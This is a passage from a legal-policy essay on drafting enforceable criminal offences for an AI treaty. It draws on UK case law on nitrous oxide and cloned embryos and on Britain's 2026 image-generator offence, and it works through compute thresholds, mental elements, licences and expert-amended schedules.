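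This is perhaps the closest law in force to the test clause in breadth, but its offences are narrower than its definition. To convict someone of possession with intent to supply, the prosecution must prove that the person knew or suspected the substance was psychoactive, and intended to supply it for somebody to consume for that effect. Police found 408 small canisters of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in Sonny Chapman's car and another 13,800 in his storage unit. He said nearly all of them were for whipping cream in his catering business, and the prosecution had to disprove this.

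Defendants soon argued that nitrous oxide was exempt as a medicinal product because doctors and dentists have long used it as an anaesthetic. In August 2017, a trial at Southwark Crown Court collapsed after the prosecution's own expert considered the gas exempt (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures*). The Independent reported that Judge Paul Garlick dismissed the charges in a second case that month for the same reason, though his ruling did not bind other courts. Officials insisted that supplying the gas for its effects was still illegal.

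The Court of Appeal settled the point that autumn, when Chapman and three others challenged their convictions. It held that whether a product is medicinal depends on the facts of each case, including how the maker distributes it and how people use it. The exemption did not apply to these canisters because they came from the catering trade and the defendants meant people to inhale the gas for fun, although the same gas can be a medicine in a maternity ward.

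Daniel Halpin was caught between the two sets of rulings. In September 2017, police found him selling the gas at a festival. He believed, from news of the collapsed trials, that the Act did not cover it (Burgess, 2021, *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*). He pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence, which an appeal court cut from 12 months to 11. His mistake about the law was no defence, although at least one judge had made the same mistake.

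A year later, Kirk Rochester argued that nitrous oxide affects the brain only indirectly. In their advice on poppers, liquids that people sniff for a brief high, the government's drug advisers had said that indirect effects did not count, and a minister had accepted their view. In 2018, the Court of Appeal held that it could not use that advice to interpret the Act, and that an indirect effect was enough. It also refused to read the Act narrowly in the defendant's favour. Burgess warns that the ruling puts the legal status of poppers in doubt again. A minister's guidance on what a vague AI ban excludes may likewise give a defendant little protection in court.

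Burgess also found large differences in sentences. One man received 42 months for selling hundreds of canisters at a festival in July 2016, while Rochester received two months for 165 canisters at another festival a week later. The men's records and pleas may explain part of the gap. But the 2016 Act also gives judges no ranking of drugs by harm, unlike the 1971 Act, which sorts them into three classes.

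The 2016 Act changed the market. The Home Office reported in 2018 that 332 shops had stopped selling these substances and that their use had fallen considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. There had been about 270 prosecutions. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and new substances were still appearing, possibly because inventing one still let a dealer avoid the 1971 Act's heavier penalties. The Conversation's *We predicted banning legal highs wouldn't work* argued that use had shifted towards prisoners and homeless people. Burgess judged that the 2016 Act had failed to achieve most of its goals.

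An open definition can evidently support convictions, but for a year or two even judges disagreed about how the law applied to nitrous oxide, a gas chemists had known since the eighteenth century. In November 2023, the UK government added nitrous oxide by name to the list of drugs controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971.

### An embryo without fertilisation

Sometimes a new technology falls outside a law's literal words. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep human embryos outside the body without a licence. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to clone mammals by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. This method creates an embryo without fertilisation.

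Bruno Quintavalle, of the ProLife Alliance, asked the courts to declare that cloned embryos fell outside the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, hoping to show that the law had a gap Parliament needed to fill. A High Court judge agreed with him in November 2001, and within weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. But in 2003 the House of Lords ruled unanimously that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along. The judges reasoned that Parliament had wanted to control the creation of human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to create one. They held that the words about fertilisation showed when an embryo began to count and did not exclude embryos created another way.

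A separate provision of the Act banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, and no licence could permit it. Quintavalle argued that if the Act covered cloning at all, this provision must forbid it. The judges declined to extend the ban to cloning, because cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg.

Could a criminal court do the same for a new kind of AI? Suppose a statute imprisons anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without permission. A company then builds an equally powerful model on a machine that multiplies numbers with beams of light and performs no floating-point operations. A prosecutor could borrow the reasoning in *Quintavalle* and argue that legislators wanted to control very powerful models, and counted FLOP because everyone measured training that way at the time.

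A British judge might well accept this argument if a regulator wanted the company to apply for a permit. Nobody was on trial in *Quintavalle*, and the ruling mainly meant that scientists would need a licence in future. An engineer facing prison could reply that she read the statute, saw a unit that did not apply to her machine, and had no reason to expect a judge to ignore it. Her argument is better than the prosecutor's, though his is not hopeless, because the European Court of Human Rights lets judges develop an offence gradually.

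American courts would be stricter still. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had transported a stolen aeroplane, and prosecutors charged him under a law on stolen motor vehicles, which covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because people would take those words to mean something that moves on land. Even if the law's purpose extended to aeroplanes, people were entitled to fair warning in language they would understand.

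As written, the test clause's phrase "any project related to artificial intelligence" could easily include a machine that computes with light. Judges would have more trouble deciding what to exclude. The House of Lords had a clear idea of a human embryo and a well-documented purpose to guide it, but the clause gives judges no similarly clear concept or purpose.

### What a laboratory can measure

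Chemical laws can use open definitions partly because chemists can identify a substance and test what it does. If a dose of a poison kills half the rats in one laboratory, a careful second laboratory should get a similar result. Even so, the defence in Chapman's case offered a professor's opinion that only a brain-scanning study could properly prove that nitrous oxide was psychoactive. The judges refused to admit the opinion and remarked that the law did not require such proof.

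Some properties of AI models are about as easy to measure as those of a chemical, and others are much harder.

| AI property | Closest chemical property | How good is the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Quantity produced | Good: inspectors can check it against chips and time |
| Exact contents of a model file | Molecular structure | Good for identical copies, poor for altered ones |
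| Score on a fixed test | Toxicity | Fair: the result depends on how people run the test |
| Ability to escape human control | None | Poor: no accepted test measures it |
| Developer's purpose | Purpose of holding a chemical | Good where records show it, but one model can serve many purposes |

An inspector can compute a digital fingerprint from a model's file and compare it with that of a forbidden model. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so a developer can evade this check even more easily than a chemist can alter a molecule. A rule about "substantially similar" files would cover lightly modified copies, but not a model with the same skills that another company trained from scratch, because its numbers can be entirely different. Chemists can often reasonably guess a drug's effects from its structure, but nobody can yet reliably infer a large model's abilities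 from its numbers.

Tests of what a model can do are closer to tests of toxicity, but their results are less stable. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer on 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

A statute that banned models "able to" break into the computer would have to specify how many attempts count and which tools testers may give the model, since a model that fails with a plain text window may succeed once it can run programs. Better prompts can also make a model more capable, a problem that laws on poisons do not face.

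Purpose is also harder to prove for a general-purpose model than for a chemical. A tonne of nerve agent has almost no innocent use, but a company can honestly say that it built a frontier model to write software and answer questions, even if the model can also plan an attack. The number of copies of a finished model shows little about purpose, because anyone with the file can copy it in minutes. Training records are better evidence. The London engineer's code shows that she rewarded her agent for breaking into computers, though not whether she wanted to protect her customers or rob them. The amount of computation can also show that a stated purpose is implausible. If a hospital booked a million times the computation that the researcher used for her sorting tool and said it was for the same task, an inspector would have good reason to ask what it was really building.

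## How could the offence be drafted so that courts would enforce it?

In 2026, Britain created an offence covering tools for producing images of child sexual abuse. It is aimed at AI models, although its wording never mentions artificial intelligence, and an individual who commits it can be imprisoned for five years. Someone repairing the test clause could borrow a good deal from it.

### Britain's offence on image generators

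Britain had already outlawed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not the models that produced them. Offenders fine-tuned ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sold the resulting models, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for such material, found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

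Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so a model file qualifies. Older statutes define the images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both.

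The mental element depends on what the person did. If they made or adapted the tool, the prosecution must show that they did so "for use" in creating the images. Someone who only possessed or supplied it has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Someone who received the tool without asking for it also has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, as the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026*. A director or manager is also guilty if the company committed the offence with their "consent or connivance".

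The hospital researcher can tell that this section does not apply to her, because her tool sorts reports and cannot generate images. The position is less clear for a programmer who removes the safety filters from an image model and advertises that it will draw whatever a customer wants. He has adapted the model, but a jury would have to decide whether he adapted it for making abuse images. The factsheet's statement that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" is reassuring for companies whose general-purpose models other people misuse, but it does not bind a court. It is also too broad, because the offence would cover a developer who optimises a model for abuse images.

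In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the section as not yet in force, so no court had been able to clarify such cases. Even so, the offence is much easier to apply than the test clause, mainly because the law already defined the forbidden images. A ban on uncontrollable AI has no equally well-defined output, so its drafter has to find something else to measure.

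### Rewriting the test clause

Written out in full, the test clause might read:

> No person shall carry out any project related to artificial intelligence. Any individual who takes part shall be liable to imprisonment.

Suppose the negotiators want to prevent AI that people cannot control. They can start by separating what states must do from what individuals must not do:

> Article 1. Each Party shall prevent the development of AI systems that people cannot control.
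>
> Article 2. Each Party shall make it a crime to take part in any project related to artificial intelligence.

The treaty now has a stated purpose, which a court can use when it interprets Article 2. The vague idea of control appears only in Article 1, where governments can argue about its meaning without affecting anyone's criminal liability. Article 2 is still far too broad, but the drafter can now narrow it without weakening the promise that states make to each other. The drawback is that some work that a state must prevent will not be a crime, so the state will need inspectors and licences to deal with it.

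Next, the drafter replaces "take part in any project related to" with particular acts:

> Article 2. Each Party shall make it a crime to train an artificial intelligence model, or to supply computing time for training one.

This removes the doubt about the journalist, the electrician and the company that designs graphics chips. A government engineer who tests a suspect model also commits no offence, provided she only runs it. But a list of acts leaves gaps. A thief who copies a finished model does not train anything, and it is debatable whether averaging the parameters of two models counts as training. The drafter could add these acts, as the British drafters added possession and supply, but would have to define each one.

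The hospital researcher is still in danger, because fine-tuning is training. A compute threshold protects her:

> Article 2. Each Party shall make it a crime to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, or to supply computing time for that training.

The redrafted offence no longer uses the words "artificial intelligence". A schedule can define training as any process in which a computer sets a model's adjustable numbers from data. The hospital's bed formula meets that definition, but fitting it to a thousand days of records takes only about 6,000 operations, far below the limit, so nobody needs to decide whether regression is AI. The researcher used about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the limit.

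The schedule should also count only the operations that one developer, or several working together, use on the model. Otherwise, anyone who fine-tuned a large downloaded model could exceed the limit.

The threshold's main weakness is that it misses small but dangerous models. To catch some of them, the drafter could add a separate offence based on the British one, such as "to make or adapt a model for use in designing a chemical weapon". That would apply even to someone who spent $8 on fine-tuning. Courts could enforce this wording because another treaty already defines a chemical weapon, whereas "for use in escaping human control" would again leave the offence's scope uncertain.

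The clause still covers people who have no idea how large a training run is, so it needs a mental element:

> Article 2. Each Party shall make it a crime for anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, or to supply computing time for that training, if they know that the total will exceed that number or deliberately avoid finding out.

The word "knowingly" alone would leave unclear whether the person must know the total number of operations or only that training is taking place. The longer wording settles this and also protects an engineer who stops at 9 × 10^24 operations without knowing that another team will continue her work. Unlike the British defence for people who possess or supply a tool, it leaves the burden of proof on the prosecution.

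A cloud company can often protect itself by calculating the most computation a customer could perform. If it rents out 25,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the customer can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in ten days. A longer rental could exceed the limit, so a careful manager would ask what it was for. The drawback of requiring this mental element is that merely careless people escape liability, and a company could deliberately keep its staff ignorant. A civil fine for failing to keep records would partly address these problems.

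Finally, the drafter limits the offence to people with control over the work:

> Article 2. Each Party shall make it a crime for a person
>
> (a) to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, or
>
> (b) to supply computing time for that training,
>
> if the person has authority to start or stop the work, and knows that the total will exceed that number or deliberately avoids finding out.

A night-shift technician who keeps the chips cool no longer commits an offence, even if he knows what they are doing. But an engineer who designs the run and needs a manager's approval may also escape liability. A company might also give formal authority to a junior employee who is expected to take the blame. The implementing law should therefore define authority by who could actually have decided to halt the run, and add a rule on directors' consent like the British one.

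| Person | Guilty under the final wording? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a laboratory who approves a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations | Yes | She has authority and knows the total |
| Cloud manager who rents out 25,000 chips for 42 days without asking why | Depends on the evidence | He may have deliberately avoided finding out |
| Technician who keeps the chips running | No | She has no authority over the run |
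| London security engineer, with a run of 9.7 × 10^21 operations | No | Her run is too small |
| Hospital researcher | No | Her run is too small |
| Head of a start-up that averages two large models | Unclear | The schedule must specify whether averaging is training |

### A schedule that experts can change

The figure of 10^25 belongs in the schedule too, because more efficient training will gradually make any fixed number less useful. Drug and chemical weapons treaties already have schedules, but the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, gives a larger role to a standing expert committee. Governments nominate the experts, who assess each proposed chemical and recommend whether to list it. The member states then decide. A new listing normally takes effect a year after states receive formal notice, and a state that cannot accept it may opt out during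 that year. Some states are bound only by listings they expressly accept.

An AI schedule would need a similar delay and a rule for training runs already under way. Suppose the limit falls from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 operations when a company is eight days into a run on 25,000 chips and has already used about 6.9 × 10^24 operations. Under the legality principle, a court could not punish the training done before the change, but the company might commit a crime by letting the run continue for another minute. The schedule should state that a lower limit applies only to training that starts after the change takes effect. Some companies would hurry to start before that date, but this is acceptable because companies need fair warning.

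Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives British ministers similar powers over the image-generator offence. They can choose the day it takes effect in England and Wales and make transitional rules.

### Rulings before the work starts

A researcher whose work is near the limit should be able to describe her plan to an authority and get an answer she can rely on. MIRI's draft agreement would create a body to clarify its limits on research, which would help the student with a paper on compressing models. But the answer has to bind anyone who could prosecute her. In October 2026, the Home Office published guidance for police on a similar British offence covering tools that make fake intimate images. The guidance is non-statutory, so a developer who followed it could not be sure that a court would agree with it.

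Canada's competition law comes closer to what she needs. It makes price-fixing punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and a company can ask the Commissioner of Competition whether a planned arrangement would break the law. The Commissioner's written opinion is binding on the Commissioner as long as the company disclosed all the material facts accurately and they remain substantially unchanged. The law does not expressly make the opinion binding on the separate prosecution service, but an AI treaty should. The US has a weaker procedure under its law against bribing foreign officials. The Department of Justice must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete request, but a favourable opinion creates only a presumption of compliance, which prosecutors can rebut.

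A ruling covers only the plan that the researcher described. If she changes her training method halfway through, she may have to ask for a new ruling. The authority will also learn trade secrets, so it needs a duty of confidentiality. It needs a deadline too, because otherwise an official could stop a project by never replying.

### Notice before liability

Some work below the limit will still worry officials. Under Article 1, a state can tell the developer in writing what to stop, and punish only those who disobey. British workplace law has used such notices since 1974. An inspector who believes that an activity carries a risk of serious injury can serve a prohibition notice that identifies the danger and orders the activity to stop. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal, and disobeying the notice can lead to two years in prison.

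Internet companies have a related protection under the image-generator offence. A company that stores a customer's file is not guilty if it did not know what the file was when the customer provided it, and promptly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. A warning from the police or a charity would usually tell the company what the file is, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not require a formal notice.

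Notices work badly against fast projects that inspectors don't know about. The 25,000 chips in the example reach 10^25 operations in less than twelve days, so an agency that took three weeks to send a letter would be too late. Notices are therefore better for enforcing the vague duty in Article 1 than the numerical limit in Article 2, because an engineer can work out for herself that she is about to commit a crime by exceeding the limit.

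### Licences and safe harbours

As drafted so far, Article 2 bans all training above 10^25 operations, including training that a government might want to allow under supervision. Adding the words "without a licence" would solve this, and British law on embryo research already works this way. Licence holders would also know in advance which work is permitted. But the officials who issue licences would gain a great deal of power over a valuable industry, so applicants would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

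A safe harbour protects a defined group of people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. British testers needed one because checking whether a model can produce abuse images may involve producing some. The government told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for this (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Developers therefore could not safely check whether their own safeguards worked.

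The Act lets ministers create a defence for testers they have authorised. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), regulations may set conditions and fees for authorisation and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it. They may also make breaking the conditions an offence, punishable only by a fine. An honest tester who makes a procedural mistake would therefore have less reason to fear prison, but might lose authorisation.

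The redrafted Article 2 does not cover running or testing a finished model, so most testers would not need this protection. A tester might need it if the test involved further training on a very large scale, for instance to find out how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

### Matching offences in every state

To avoid mismatches like those between States A, B and C, negotiators could attach a model implementing law to the treaty, with the full offence, the definitions and the counting rules. The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, offers governments a legislation kit of this kind. States need not copy the model word for word, but they should keep the threshold and the mental element the same, so that the dual criminality requirement does not block extradition.

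This can be difficult even within one country. Britain's Parliament wrote separate versions of the image-generator offence for England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland. In March 2026, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented thirty minor amendments to make them clear and consistent (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The versions in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* have nearly identical wording and the same maximum sentence of five years. But the English and Northern Irish versions cover "prohibited images", which include some drawings, while the Scottish one covers only photographs and images that look like photographs. A tool that produces only cartoons might therefore be illegal in England but legal in Scotland. The three versions may also take effect on different days.

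### Working just below the limit

A company that reads Article 2 can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations and stay within the law. Critics of precise limits object that this invites companies to do the most dangerous work the law allows. The US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi* (1930) that having a line in the law means people may deliberately go as close to it as they can without crossing it. If a court punished the company for coming close, the real limit would be an unknown lower number.

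The objection is stronger when a company disguises one large run as several small ones, for example by training two models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and then merging them. American banking law forbids a similar trick. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a payment to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, went from bank to bank, buying a cheque for less than $10,000 at each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not had to prove he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

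A similar rule for AI could add together training runs that a developer split to stay below the limit. It should require proof of that purpose. Otherwise, a laboratory that trained two unrelated models and later combined them for a good reason might commit the offence unintentionally.

A training run honestly kept just below the limit would remain legal, even if more efficient training made the model as capable as one that once needed far more computation. Officials could require developers to register runs above 10^24 operations and issue notices to stop the worrying ones, but they would sometimes spot one too late. They could then lower the limit for future runs, but they could not imprison anyone for training the existing model.

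### Who may change a crime

If an international committee can lower the limit, people may go to prison under a rule that no elected legislature has voted on. Supporters can reply that legislatures already let others fill in the details of crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the banned list to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The defendants had made the stimulant Euphoria after he had listed it. The Court unanimously held that Congress had restricted his discretion enough.

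The Attorney General is an American official, however, and American courts are more cautious about foreign bodies. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the members of an ozone treaty as binding law in American courts. It said that doing so would raise serious constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body. An expert committee could still recommend a new limit for a national agency to adopt. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term. The implementing law would have to give the agency that power in plain words. Garcia, in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, therefore goes too far in warning that the decision stops American lawmakers from leaving definitions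 to agencies.

Another safeguard, used in Britain, is a vote in Parliament. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* accepts that a power to create new offences justifies requiring Parliament to approve the regulations made under it. But members can normally only accept or reject such regulations as a whole, and they very rarely reject them.

The same Act gives ministers a power that resembles changing a compute threshold but is less worrying. Section 77 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run or help run an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ministers can amend the schedule that lists which offences count as such abuse. However, everything on that list is already a crime, and the defendant must intend to facilitate it, whereas a lower compute threshold could affect people who had no bad purpose and whose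 work had been legal.

An AI treaty therefore needs tighter limits on amendments. It could let the committee move the threshold only between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and require every national legislature to approve each change. Some legislatures would take longer than others. If State A adopted a limit of 3 × 10^24 several months before State B, dual criminality would prevent extradition between them for a run of 5 × 10^24 during those months.

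If legislatures approved the range once and let the committee choose a number within it, countries' offences would match sooner, but legislators would have to consent to changes whose effects they could not foresee. If computing became ten times cheaper, for instance, a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $140,000 instead of $1.4 million. The committee could then apply the offence to a small university project, even if the legislature had voted for the range with large companies in mind.
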